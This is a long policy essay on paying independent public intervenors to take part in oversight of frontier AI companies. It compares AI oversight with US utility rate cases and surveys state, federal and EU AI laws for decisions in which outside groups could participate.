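# Funding independent public intervenors in the oversight of frontier AI companies

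## What public intervenors do and why AI oversight might need them

A public intervenor is a person or group, independent of both the regulated company and its regulator, that joins a regulatory case to argue for members of the public whom the decision will affect. Intervenors are familiar in United States utility regulation, where state utility commissions set the prices and conditions of electricity, gas, water and telephone service. *Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono et al., 2026) counts thirteen states with programmes that pay intervenors' costs. No known regulator of frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, pays intervenors' costs.

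### One rate case, from filing to decision

When an electricity company wants to raise its rates, it applies to the state commission and files testimony from its managers and outside experts on why it needs the money. *The Increasingly Complex Role of the Utility Consumer Advocate* (Katz and Schneider, 2020) describes what usually happens next. An administrative law judge, who presides over the regulator's hearings, takes evidence in a proceeding similar to a civil trial, and the parties question the company's witnesses. The commission then makes findings of fact and sets rates, which the law requires to be "just and reasonable".

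A utility company brings lawyers, analysts and expert witnesses to hearings before its state commission. Its customers ultimately pay for them, because the commission allows the company to recover the cost through its rates. The commission's own staff also question the witnesses. The public advocate, a permanent, state-funded office, has a legal right to represent consumers or the public there. More than forty states have an office of this kind.

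A public intervenor may join them. For example, a community group might hire an economist to testify that the company has overestimated how much new equipment it needs. To submit that testimony, the group must have party status, which is the right to submit evidence, question witnesses and appeal in the regulator's case. Standing to sue in court is separate and has its own rules. A customer who only writes to the commission does not have party status. Commissions usually add public comments to the file but, as Westbrook and colleagues note, do not always give them the weight of formal testimony, and commenters can conclude that nobody wanted to hear from them.

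The file matters because the commission must base its decision on the evidentiary record, which consists of the filings, testimony and documents in the case, and not on whatever else it knows or believes. If nobody challenges the company's forecast on the record, the commission has little basis for rejecting it. The record also matters after the decision. In one Pennsylvania case that Katz and Schneider recount, the commission rejected the state consumer advocate's argument that a new statute kept certain construction costs out of customers' rates. The advocate could appeal, which someone who had only written a letter could not, and won in the state's supreme court before defending the result in the Supreme Court of the United States.

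Intervenor compensation covers a public intervenor's reasonable costs, such as an economist's fees. The regulated companies are usually charged for it, and they often recover the money from their customers. Some states pay as the costs arise. California pays afterwards, and only if the group made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. Customers may therefore fund much of the case against a rate increase as well as the company's case for it, which they pay for anyway.

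If the company's chief executive called a commissioner halfway through the hearing to argue for the increase, that would be an ex parte contact, a communication about a pending case between a decision-maker and one side, without the other parties present or informed. The economist could not rebut the executive's claims because she would not have heard them. Commissions restrict such contacts to prevent this kind of undue influence, although Westbrook and colleagues point out that a direct conversation could sometimes clear up a misunderstanding quickly.

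Capture means steering regulation, or a body meant to check it, towards a special interest and away from the public interest. It happens gradually and need not involve a bribe. The Roosevelt Institute (2020), an American think tank, points to officials who share the social background of business elites and who depend on industry for data and cooperation. In the rate case, the commission's staff may have spent ten years learning about the electricity grid mainly from the company that owns it.

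### Why the customers' chair stood empty

Every American state had a utility commission by 1940. But until the 1970s, when energy costs drove bills up sharply, the typical rate case had no party whose job was to represent customers.

The usual explanation is a collective-action problem, in which a group would gain if somebody acted but no single member would gain enough to act alone. In an invented example, an increase of $50 million a year falls on a million households, at $50 each. A lawyer and an expert would cost $150,000 and have a one-in-five chance of cutting the increase by a tenth, which would save each household $5 a year. The expected saving in the first year is $1 million for all the households together, but only $1 for each. In general, if *N* people would each save *s* with probability *p*, and the effort costs *c*, the group should act whenever *pNs* exceeds *c*, but a person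 acting alone has reason to do so only if *ps* exceeds *c*. When *N* is a million, many efforts that are worthwhile for the group are not worthwhile for any one member.

The company does not have this difficulty, because it stands to gain or lose the full million dollars and can pass on the cost of defending its side.

Effective participation takes more than money. Katz and Schneider add that it requires time in and out of the hearing room and knowledge of administrative law, engineering and finance, and that one customer's concerns may differ from those of customers in general. The company also controls most of the relevant facts. Utilities, they write, "parsimoniously dole out the information" that their opponents need. Both used to run state advocates' offices, so they are hardly neutral about the value of such offices, but their point about information holds regardless, because a company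 knows its own costs better than anyone outside it.

Katz and Schneider see no inherent reason why a commission can't look after customers itself, and in their experience many staff and some commissioners do so conscientiously. But they argue that a commission must by law balance the company's interests against the customers', while an advocate is free to press one side as hard as the evidence allows. A commission is also unlikely to appeal its own decisions.

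### Tripartism: a third party at the table

Ayres and Braithwaite made the best-known theoretical case for outside groups in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They proposed what they called tripartism to solve a particular puzzle about regulatory capture.

Regulators and companies often do better when they cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow an example from John Scholz, in which an agency polices sulphur pollution. If the agency overlooks technical breaches and the company responds by finding its own, cheaper way to cut emissions, sulphur emissions fall by 100 tons and the company pays $2 million. If the agency insists on every rule and the company does the legal minimum, emissions fall by only 75 tons and the company pays $3 million. Each side is tempted to exploit the other's goodwill, but cooperation can last if the same people expect to keep meeting, since either can punish bad faith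 next time. But long acquaintance also leads to capture and corruption. The standard precautions, such as rotating inspectors and narrowing their discretion, work by breaking up the familiarity that made cooperation possible.

The two authors then treat capture as a matter of degree. Let α be the weight that a regulator gives to the company's interests, leaving 1 − α for its own mission. The company breaks the rules, and the regulator must decide whether to respond. Call the regulator's payoff from letting the matter go *S*, the company's payoff in that event *T*, and the payoff to each if both play tough *P*. The regulator stops punishing once

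(1 − α)*S* + α*T* > *P*, or equivalently α > (*P* − *S*)/(*T* − *S*).

If one puts the company's costs in the sulphur example on the same scale as the tonnage, so that *S* is 50, *P* is 75 and *T* is 125, the threshold comes to one third. A regulator can thus give most of its weight to the public and still let the cheating pass. (A little sympathy can help, on the same model: a regulator that cares somewhat about the company's costs is less tempted to pile pointless demands on a firm that is already cooperating.)

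Tripartism adds public interest groups to the regulatory process and gives them three powers. They can see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and sue or prosecute under the statute just as the regulator can. A company that wants to cheat unchallenged must then win over the regulator and every group able to act. If each costs the same to win over, *N* groups multiply the cost of capture by *N* + 1, while the profit from cheating stays the same.

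Ayres and Braithwaite's clearest example of tripartism is workplace safety. An elected union representative accompanies the government inspector, sits in on the meeting at the end of the visit, receives the report and can pursue enforcement if the inspector unreasonably declines to. When they wrote their book, most Australian states had recently adopted something similar. A party to a rate case has some of these powers, chiefly over evidence and appeals, but tripartism also gives the outside group a part in the bargaining between regulator and company and in the decision to prosecute. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed it for applying rules that a legislature had already settled, and thought that writing the rules would require broader participation than a single group could supply.

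They argued that legal rights alone would fail, because a group that has a seat but can't understand the documents provides little check. They therefore wanted the state to give weaker parties enough money to hire competent consultants.

In *Tripartism* (1991), the article that preceded the book, Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical" and asked for trials in practice. An early study by Scholz counts against the theory, as it found workplace-safety enforcement in thirty-four American states less effective where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that he measured involvement by complaints per worker, and that bad enforcement may well cause complaints. The reply is fair, but it means only that the study doesn't refute the theory, not that it supports it. A later critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate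 the "subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups". This objection challenges the model's central assumption that the added groups want what the public wants.

### Who watches frontier AI companies

Oversight of frontier AI companies is divided among courts, regulators and the companies themselves. Courts apply the general law of injury, contract and fraud. Data-protection authorities regulate the use of personal information. Newer legislation, such as the European Union's AI Act, imposes duties specific to AI, though regulators still rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. Inside the companies, boards and a few unusual ownership structures are supposed to limit commercial pressure.

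Very little of this lets an outside group take part. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, found that procedures for challenging AI decisions mostly serve individuals with individual complaints. Group lawsuits need a recognised legal wrong and, in some countries, a concrete injury, so they are poorly suited to preventing harm that has not yet happened. Groups that want to influence a technology company often rely on personal connections or public scandal. Companies have also run their own consultations. In 2023, for example, Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for its model Claude. But in such consultations the company chooses the question and decides what to do with the answer, and participants have nothing like party status.

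In late 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board, whose task was to protect a public mission, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff threatened to resign, investors objected, and Altman returned. Outsiders did check the board, as Cohen and Suzor observe, but the most visible were employees and financial partners such as Microsoft. Both groups had large, concentrated stakes, so the collective-action argument would lead us to expect their involvement.

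*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) starts from the same argument but reaches the opposite conclusion. Because the benefits of technology rules are concentrated and their costs diffuse, he argues, the largest companies will shape any special rules meant to restrain them, so society would do better to rely on general law. If he is right, there should be few AI proceedings for anyone to intervene in. Anyone designing a new regulator should take his warning seriously. But general law mostly applies after the damage is done, and it does nothing to help a million people with small stakes find one another. Where lawmakers have already decided to regulate, his argument is as much a reason to fund a counterweight to the companies as to go without one.

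### Where the comparison with utilities may break

Utility practice cannot settle whether such a counterweight would work on AI companies, because the two settings differ in at least three ways.

The most obvious difference between utility regulation and AI oversight is that no regulator sets AI companies' prices. A rate case begins because a utility needs permission to charge more, and it ends with the commission setting a rate. Utilities accept this control in return for an exclusive territory, whereas AI companies compete with one another and set their own prices. Disputes over AI are about whether to release a model, what it should refuse to do or how much testing is enough, and there is no agreed way to measure the public interest in any of them. There is also no regulated rate through which to recover an intervenor's costs. However, utility commissions also decide where power lines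 and plants may go, and in those cases an intervenor may contribute knowledge of a local cemetery or a stretch of water that no official database records. Intervention can therefore work without a price to set, but it is harder to see how it could work if the company did not have to apply for anything.

It is less clear whom an intervenor would represent in AI oversight than in utility regulation. A utility can list its customers, and for most of the history of rate cases they wanted much the same thing, though households with and without solar panels can now be on opposite sides. Many of the people AI affects have never bought it. An employer's system may score a job applicant who does not know the system exists, and a group that speaks credibly for users may have no claim to speak for that applicant. Cohen and Suzor describe the public for a general-purpose model as fluid, growing as new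 uses and effects appear.

The third difference is speed. Utility cases move so slowly that intervenors in some states wait months or years to be reimbursed. An AI company can change or release a model in weeks, and its consultations tend to be short and narrow because the product deadline comes first. A slow proceeding gives outsiders time to be heard if the company must wait for the outcome, and Cohen and Suzor count this kind of delay among the benefits of dividing power. Otherwise, experts will be testifying about a model that the company has already replaced.

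Party status, paid experts, a permanent advocate and limits on private contact might change what frontier AI companies do, or they might only add a hearing. A hearing is easy to add, and a company may welcome one because it can later say that it listened. An intervenor can influence a company only if somebody other than the company has a decision to make and the company is bound by that decision.

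## Finding a decision in which the public can intervene

Suppose a foundation gives a community group in California $500,000 to oppose the release of a new AI model. The group hires a lawyer and two experts on model testing, and they write a strong report. Under current state law, the company may release the model on the day it publishes its own account of the risks, and no official has to agree. The group can send its report to newspapers, which it could do without a lawyer, but it has no case to join and nowhere to file the report.

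Even a decision that binds the company helps intervenors only if the official must base it on an evidentiary record and outsiders have a right to add to that record. Otherwise the official may ignore the report from the intervenors' experts or never receive it.

### Four kinds of decision

Rulemaking is the easiest kind of decision for the public to take part in. When a US federal agency writes a rule, it normally has to publish a draft, let anyone comment in writing and respond to the significant comments. Section 553 of title 5 of the United States Code sets out this procedure and also lets any interested person petition the agency for a new rule. But a commenter cannot question a company's experts or demand its documents. A rule also covers a whole industry, so commenting on how much testing companies should do gives a group no say in whether a particular company did it.

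Approval, or licensing, is closer to the rate case. The company must apply and cannot go ahead until an official agrees, so it has a reason to answer awkward questions. The decision concerns a particular product, on which an expert can testify. Delay also costs the company money, which gives outsiders some bargaining power even when their evidence is middling. (Companies object to approval regimes for the same reason.)

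A third possibility is review of a safety framework, the document in which a frontier AI company sets out how it will identify and reduce severe risks. If an official must accept or reject the framework, the review is a form of approval. If the company only has to publish the framework, or an auditor only checks whether the company followed it, outsiders get information they can quote but have no decision to contest.

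Enforcement comes last, after a company has broken a rule, and outsiders have the least control over it. An agency chooses which cases to bring, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's refusal to bring one. The agency and the company can also end a case between themselves. In a 1970s broadcasting dispute (court opinion on Justia), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Sonderling, the owner of a Chicago-area radio station, over a programme. Sonderling thought the fine was illegal but paid it because fighting it would have cost too much. Groups with members among the listeners then asked the FCC to reconsider, arguing that the public had lost something too. The FCC doubted that they had standing to ask but agreed to clarify its policy.

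Those listeners thought the penalty too harsh. With AI companies, an outside group would more often worry that a settlement was too lenient, but it would meet the same obstacle. This is why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to be able to prosecute. None of the AI laws and bills below gives them that power.

### How television viewers won a place in a licensing case

Even in licensing cases, outsiders did not always have a right to intervene. The best-known American precedent concerns WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, whose licence came up for renewal in 1964. Representatives of the local Black community petitioned the FCC to refuse the renewal. According to *Administrative Law-Community Representatives Have Standing To Challenge FCC License Renewal*, a case note in the *Michigan Law Review*, they alleged that WLBT had consistently violated the fairness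 doctrine, which required broadcasters to present all sides of controversial public issues. Casebriefs' *Office Of Communication Of The United Church Of Christ v. FCC* also lists complaints of racial and religious discrimination and excessive advertising. The petitioners, who included an arm of the United Church of Christ, asked to intervene on behalf of themselves and all other television viewers in the state.

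The FCC refused to let the viewers intervene. Until then, it had admitted only those who could lose money because of a licence, such as a rival station, or whose own signal the licensed station would interfere with. The viewers had neither kind of injury, and the FCC maintained that it represented them itself. It then renewed the licence for one year, with conditions, without holding a hearing.

In *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed the FCC's decision to renew the station's licence without a hearing. It held that the FCC had not justified skipping the hearing, and that the petitioners could take part as responsible representatives of the listening community because the FCC needed them to judge whether the station had served the public interest. The FCC did not have to admit every viewer, and could set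 reasonable rules for deciding which groups were responsible representatives and how many to hear.

The viewers got their hearing, but the FCC renewed the licence again. They appealed a second time, and in 1969 the court found the agency's conduct of the case "beyond repair", a phrase quoted in later opinions collected by Syfert, an index of legal citations. Among other errors, the hearing examiner had put the burden of proof on the intervenors rather than the station. The court cancelled the renewal and told the FCC to invite new applicants.

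The case took five years, and the right to join was not enough to make a reluctant agency listen to the viewers. They won because they could appeal and because the station had to renew its licence every three years, which no frontier AI company has to do.

### Joining a case and appealing it

Party status before an agency is distinct from standing to sue, though the 1966 court treated them as much the same. Syfert lists nineteen later opinions under the heading of whether the two are interchangeable. In one of them, *Envirocare of Utah v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1999), a radioactive waste disposal company wanted to contest its competitors' licences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to admit it, and the D.C. Circuit agreed that an agency need not use the courts' tests for standing. Within the limits of its statute, an agency may admit people who could not sue and exclude some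 who could.

Federal courts have less freedom than agencies to choose whom they hear. Under Article III of the Constitution, a person who sues must show a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused and the court can remedy. An agency can hear someone who has no such injury, but that person may be unable to challenge the agency's decision in court. For example, Jon Gettman exercised his right to petition the Drug Enforcement Administration to reclassify marijuana. The agency denied his petition, and the D.C. Circuit held in 2002 that he lacked standing to challenge the denial.

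The gravest harms from frontier AI lie in the future and would fall on nearly everyone. Federal courts tend to call concern about such harms a generalised grievance and leave it to the legislature. A job applicant already rejected by a hiring model could show standing more easily than a group worried that next year's model will help someone build a weapon. State courts apply their own standing rules, which are often looser.

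A legislature can't abolish the Article III test, but it can explicitly give outsiders party status. The Atomic Energy Act, for example, requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to grant a hearing to any person "whose interest may be affected". A legislature can also give a public official the power to appeal, and it can require the agency to answer intervenors' evidence in its written decision, which helps any party that has standing and sues.

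### The state laws: much to read, little to contest

In 2023 OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the federal government then turned against regulation, and that the emerging consensus is a milder approach in which companies write, carry out and publish safety frameworks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, follows that pattern. A large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within fifteen days. No official decides whether the framework is good enough or whether the company may release the model.

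Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, which must review companies' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a group that reports an incident cannot find out what the company reported about it. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Certain employees can sue if a company retaliates against them for raising safety concerns, which protects a source of evidence but gives nobody outside the company a say in its decisions.

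New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), in the trade publication The Paypers, the state has already opened registration for large developers, which will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The legislature first passed a stronger bill that barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given the attorney general a substantive question to litigate. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. They also put an oversight office with the power to write rules inside the Department of Financial Services. New York agencies must generally publish proposed rules and take comments, so outside groups will have a chance to comment on the office's rules, which they largely lack in California.

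Illinois requires more checking. Its SB 315, signed by the governor in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. An auditor may find things that no outside group could, and its work could give intervenors good evidence in another forum. But an audit has no parties, so it offers no hearing at which a civil-society group could argue that the auditor asked the wrong questions.

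### Europe: an official with real powers and a narrow door

The European Union's AI Act gives its regulator, the European Commission, more to decide. The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office and can designate a model as posing systemic risk, which obliges the company to test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

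Nearly all the procedural rights belong to the company. It can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, respond to preliminary findings before a fine and challenge the fine in court. Two kinds of outsider have a formal way to raise concerns. Firms that build a general-purpose model into their own products can lodge a complaint about its provider, and a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a risk. Neither is a public intervenor in the ordinary sense. The Act lets any person complain about a breach to a national market surveillance authority, but it reserves supervision of general-purpose models to the Commission, so a complaint about one of these models goes to an authority that does not supervise them.

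Outsiders had a larger role in writing the code of practice that companies can use to show they comply. Independent experts drafted it between 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants, including companies, academics and civil-society groups. The process loosely resembled a rulemaking. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. People who disliked the final text had no right to a reasoned answer, and the process ended before anyone applied the code to a particular model.

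### The FRONTIER Act: many deadlines, few openings

Congress has produced the most detailed scheme. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Representative Lori Trahan as co-sponsor, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its framework and reporting duties resemble those in state laws. The bill grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, whose requirements in these areas closely tracked state law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But the FRONTIER Act adds rulemakings, licensed assessors and emergency orders, each of which involves a decision by a federal official.

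The public would have the most opportunity to intervene in the first six months after the bill's enactment. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing assessors and criteria for deciding when a modified model needs a new risk assessment, all through notice and comment under section 553. The Under Secretary would then review the framework requirements every year and the thresholds that determine which companies the law covers every two years. The thresholds could only go up, so a group could use the review to oppose releasing companies from the law but not to bring more under it.

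Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. The organization would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have fourteen days to say what it would do about any recommended corrections, and the organization would have seven more to give an opinion on that response. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within thirty days of receiving it. The company and the organization might therefore finish their exchange before an outside group could read the report.

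No one would have to approve the result, either. The civil penalties in this part of the bill apply to companies that fail to hire an assessor, give it access or file the required reports. A company that rejected a recommendation and honestly reported doing so could carry on without facing these penalties. The Under Secretary could order another assessment. The assessor would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

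Outsiders would also have trouble getting the evidence. The bill exempts assessment materials held by the Under Secretary from the Freedom of Information Act. If a company redacted too much of the public version, the Under Secretary, the federal attorney general or a participating state attorney general could ask for a review, but a member of the public could not. Under the bill's rule on incident reports, which repeats California's almost word for word, the Under Secretary "shall" review the companies' reports and "may" review the public's.

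The emergency orders come closest to a contested case. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside a company, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. The company could apply for a hearing within ten days and would receive all the information the Secretary relied on. The Secretary would have to justify the order and decide within thirty days of the application.

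No one else could ask for this hearing, and the bill gives no one else a right to join it. A group that wanted to keep the restriction could not testify. Those seeking an order in the first place could submit a report but could not force a decision, because the bill does not require the Secretary to act and *Heckler* would make a refusal hard to challenge. Even if a later draft admitted intervenors, they would have at most forty days from the provisional order to find money, hire an expert, obtain clearance to see sensitive documents and testify. Reimbursement a year later would not help them much with that.

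The bill gives a right to intervene to the attorney general of the United States, who could join an enforcement suit brought by a state. State attorneys general are the best placed outsiders, because they could opt in to receive incident and assessment reports, ask for a review of redactions, and sue for penalties or an injunction. A consumer group would therefore probably achieve more by persuading one state attorney general than by writing many letters to the federal government.

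The licensing of assessors offers the public a better opportunity to intervene. The Under Secretary would have to find that an applicant was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan, and would have to revoke the licence if that changed. This is an approval decision about a named organisation, and evidence could show whether the organisation meets the standard. The bill leaves much of the procedure to regulation, so groups could use the first comment period to ask for public notice of each application, a right to object and a written answer. The gain would be modest and would concern the assessor rather than the model, but it would not need a new act of Congress.

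LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the science committee. Targeted News Service carried Trahan's 19 November announcement of an updated version, with the full text to follow. The July bill would have barred states from placing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, and Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as its targets. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the revised bill would not override stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. Groups would therefore keep any opportunities to intervene that the states provide, but would still have no federal standard to hold a company to.

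### Approval regimes, formal and informal

Two other federal proposals would give officials more decisions to make. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take eighteen months to start. According to Transformer, all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. None was law as of 4 December 2026.

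Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 to make developers of the most powerful models submit them to a Department of Energy programme for testing before release. An application to release a model would give an intervenor a specific question to address and a date to work to, and the company would need an answer before it could proceed.

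An approval requirement would not guarantee a hearing. Federal law requires a trial-type hearing only where the statute behind the decision calls for one "on the record". Without those or similar words, an agency can approve a product after reading the company's file and talking to its staff. The wording of one clause may therefore matter as much to public intervenors as the choice between disclosure and approval. A proposed California AI Safety Commission would face the same choice.

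The agency also needs enough staff for its decision to have a real effect. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) considers a pre-release check by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and concludes that the check would bind companies only in proportion to the center's capacity. If the staff can't keep up with releases, they will approve models without proper review or delay them for no good reason, and an intervenor's evidence could lengthen the queue. The institute notes that with roughly five frontier companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. The small number of companies should also help intervenors, because five companies might produce a few dozen important applications a year, few enough for a small group of specialists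 to follow.

The government's handling of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model in summer 2026 showed how little an approval can offer the public when it follows no set procedure. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began with a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an account by the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The think tank describes this as formalising government approval of frontier models, but "formalising" seems the wrong word. The government delayed a product and then allowed it without a public application, a published standard or a record on which anyone else could comment.

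OpenAI may have agreed voluntarily. The Center for American Progress doubts that the agreement was entirely voluntary, because the company had seen the administration use export controls against its competitor Anthropic. Either way, neither people who thought the launch too early nor customers who thought the delay pointless could take part in the decision. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would be the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so the act could move some of these decisions into a written procedure. It might not cover requests that companies choose to accept.

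| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | What an official decides | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Whether to sue over a breach | Report an incident |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | What rules to write; whether to sue | Comment on proposed rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Whether to act on a breach | No part in the audit |
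| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Whether a model poses systemic risk; whether to restrict it or fine the company | Complain, if a firm building on the model |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | In House committee; revised version announced in November | Rules, assessors' licences and emergency orders | Comment on rules; report an incident |
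| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Whether a company may release an advanced model | Join the case, if the final law provides a public hearing |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Whether to block a model or limit growth in capabilities | Join the case, on the same condition |

### The forum that exists: power for data centres

People can already cross-examine witnesses about the growth of AI before state utility commissions. Data centres need enormous amounts of electricity, and when a utility asks to build plants or change its rates to serve them, the commission opens a case that the usual parties can join.

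Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, held one of the most important of these cases. Dominion Energy, the state's biggest electricity company, asked for $822 million more in base rates for 2026 and a further $345 million for 2027. The attorney general's consumer counsel represented customers, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, represented the companies that own the data centres. In November 2025 the State Corporation Commission approved smaller increases of $565.7 million for 2026 and $209.9 million for 2027. The first took effect in January 2026.

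The commission also created a separate rate class, starting in 2027, for customers that use 25 megawatts or more. They must sign fourteen-year contracts and pay for at least 85 per cent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60 per cent of the generation. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts but uses only 20 will still pay for 85 megawatts of transmission and distribution and 60 megawatts of generation. Without such a minimum, households could have to pay for equipment that a utility built for computing demand that never arrived. Rate cases handle this dispute well because everyone is arguing about who pays a known kind of cost.

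A Michigan case from the following month involved a frontier AI company more directly but gave the public less opportunity to take part. DTE Electric sought approval of special contracts to supply about 1.4 gigawatts to a data centre in Saline Township, which developers planned for OpenAI and Oracle. It asked the commission to decide without a contested hearing, as Michigan law allows when a change will not raise costs for other customers. Attorney General Dana Nessel wanted a contested hearing so that her office could test DTE's claim that those costs would not rise, and she objected that DTE had blacked out much of the contracts. The commission approved the contracts in December 2025 without a contested hearing, but with conditions meant to protect other customers. The contracts run for at least nineteen years and require payment for at least 80 per cent of the contracted capacity.

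Even a full hearing would not have covered the models that OpenAI planned to run there. A utility commission has only the powers that its legislature gave it, and these concern rates, reliable service and the building of utility plant. The company appearing before the commission is the utility, while the AI company is the utility's customer or, as in Saline Township, a future tenant of that customer. If an intervenor offered an expert on dangerous model capabilities, the other side would object that the testimony was irrelevant, and the judge would very likely agree. If a commission refused to approve a power supply because it thought a model unsafe, a court would probably overturn the refusal as outside the commission's authority.

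An intervenor might still slow an AI company down by delaying its electricity, but such delays affect careful and careless companies alike, and a company that can't get power in Michigan can run the same model in Texas. A group that argued about model safety in a rate case would also risk its credibility on the question the commission can decide, which is whether a family in Saline should pay for OpenAI's power lines.

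## Deciding who may represent the affected public

A consumer group that argues for lower electricity rates is probably right about what most customers want, even if it is wrong about the economics. An intervenor in an AI case could not rely on such a shared interest.

Cohen and Suzor define an AI company's "public stakeholders" as outsiders who are affected by its products, depend on them or have an interest in their deployment. That could be nearly everyone, so a regulator needs to start from a particular decision and ask who would bear its consequences, whether or not they are customers.

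### Who bears the consequences

Users are the easiest members of the affected public to find, because they have accounts. Affected workers include people whose employers use a model to supervise or replace them, and contractors who label data for AI companies. People whose writing, code, pictures or personal records were used to train a model may never have used it. Communities near data centres live with the noise and the demand for water and power. Anyone may be exposed to an accident or to misuse, and these people cannot identify themselves in advance, because nobody knows whose bank or hospital criminals will use a future model to attack.

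Utility commissions already face a milder version of this problem. Westbrook and colleagues describe a case in Washington State, where Puget Sound Energy built a liquefied natural gas plant next to the reservation of the Puyallup Tribe. The Tribe feared explosions and air pollution, but the utility commission had no power over where the plant stood. The Tribe therefore presented evidence on health and safety but also argued that the plant was larger than customers needed and that customers were paying too much of its cost. The commission rejected most of these arguments but awarded the Tribe $45,000 towards its lawyers' fees, partly because its work had benefited a broad range of customers.

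The Tribe joined the case as a neighbour and was rewarded partly for helping customers. When a regulator treats customers as the whole public, everyone else has a reason to restate their complaints as customers' complaints, and some complaints can't be restated that way.

### One release, several publics

Suppose a company asks a future licensing agency for permission to release a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The agency can allow a general release, limit the model to vetted organisations for six months, or refuse.

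Small software firms want an immediate general release, because otherwise their larger competitors will get the model first. Freelance security testers, who make their living finding the same flaws, would prefer a refusal. Programmers whose published code helped train the model mainly want to be paid. A refusal would leave them with no sales to share in, so on this question they may side with the company. People who live beside the company's data centre expect a general release to bring more computing and more noise.

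The patients of a hospital with old computers have the most to lose, and they have reasons both to support and to oppose limiting the model to a list of vetted users. Criminals could use the model to shut the hospital down, but the hospital's staff could use it to find the weak points first. The better option for the patients depends on whether the hospital would be on the list and how quickly it installs security fixes.

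No single representative could argue honestly for all these people. A vote would not settle the matter well either. If ten million users would each save an hour a month and five thousand patients might lose emergency care, the users would outvote the patients. Cohen and Suzor argue more generally that a majority may not recognise a threat to an interest everyone shares when the threat falls mainly on a marginalised group. The agency would learn more from several intervenors who disagreed with one another.

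### What four states require

A regulator that wants several intervenors still needs rules about which ones qualify. The states that pay intervenors have written such rules for utility cases, and the details differ a good deal from state to state.

| State | Who may qualify for payment | Test of need | Must the group add something distinct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Customers, representatives they authorise, and groups whose articles or bylaws authorise them to represent residential or certain small commercial customers | Cannot afford the case without undue hardship or, for a group, each member's economic interest is small beside the cost | No bar on overlapping with another party |
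| Minnesota | Tax-exempt non-profits organised in the state; Tribal governments | For non-profits, fewer than 30 full-time-equivalent staff and an average payroll below $600,000 a year for commission cases | Yes, an interest not otherwise adequately represented |
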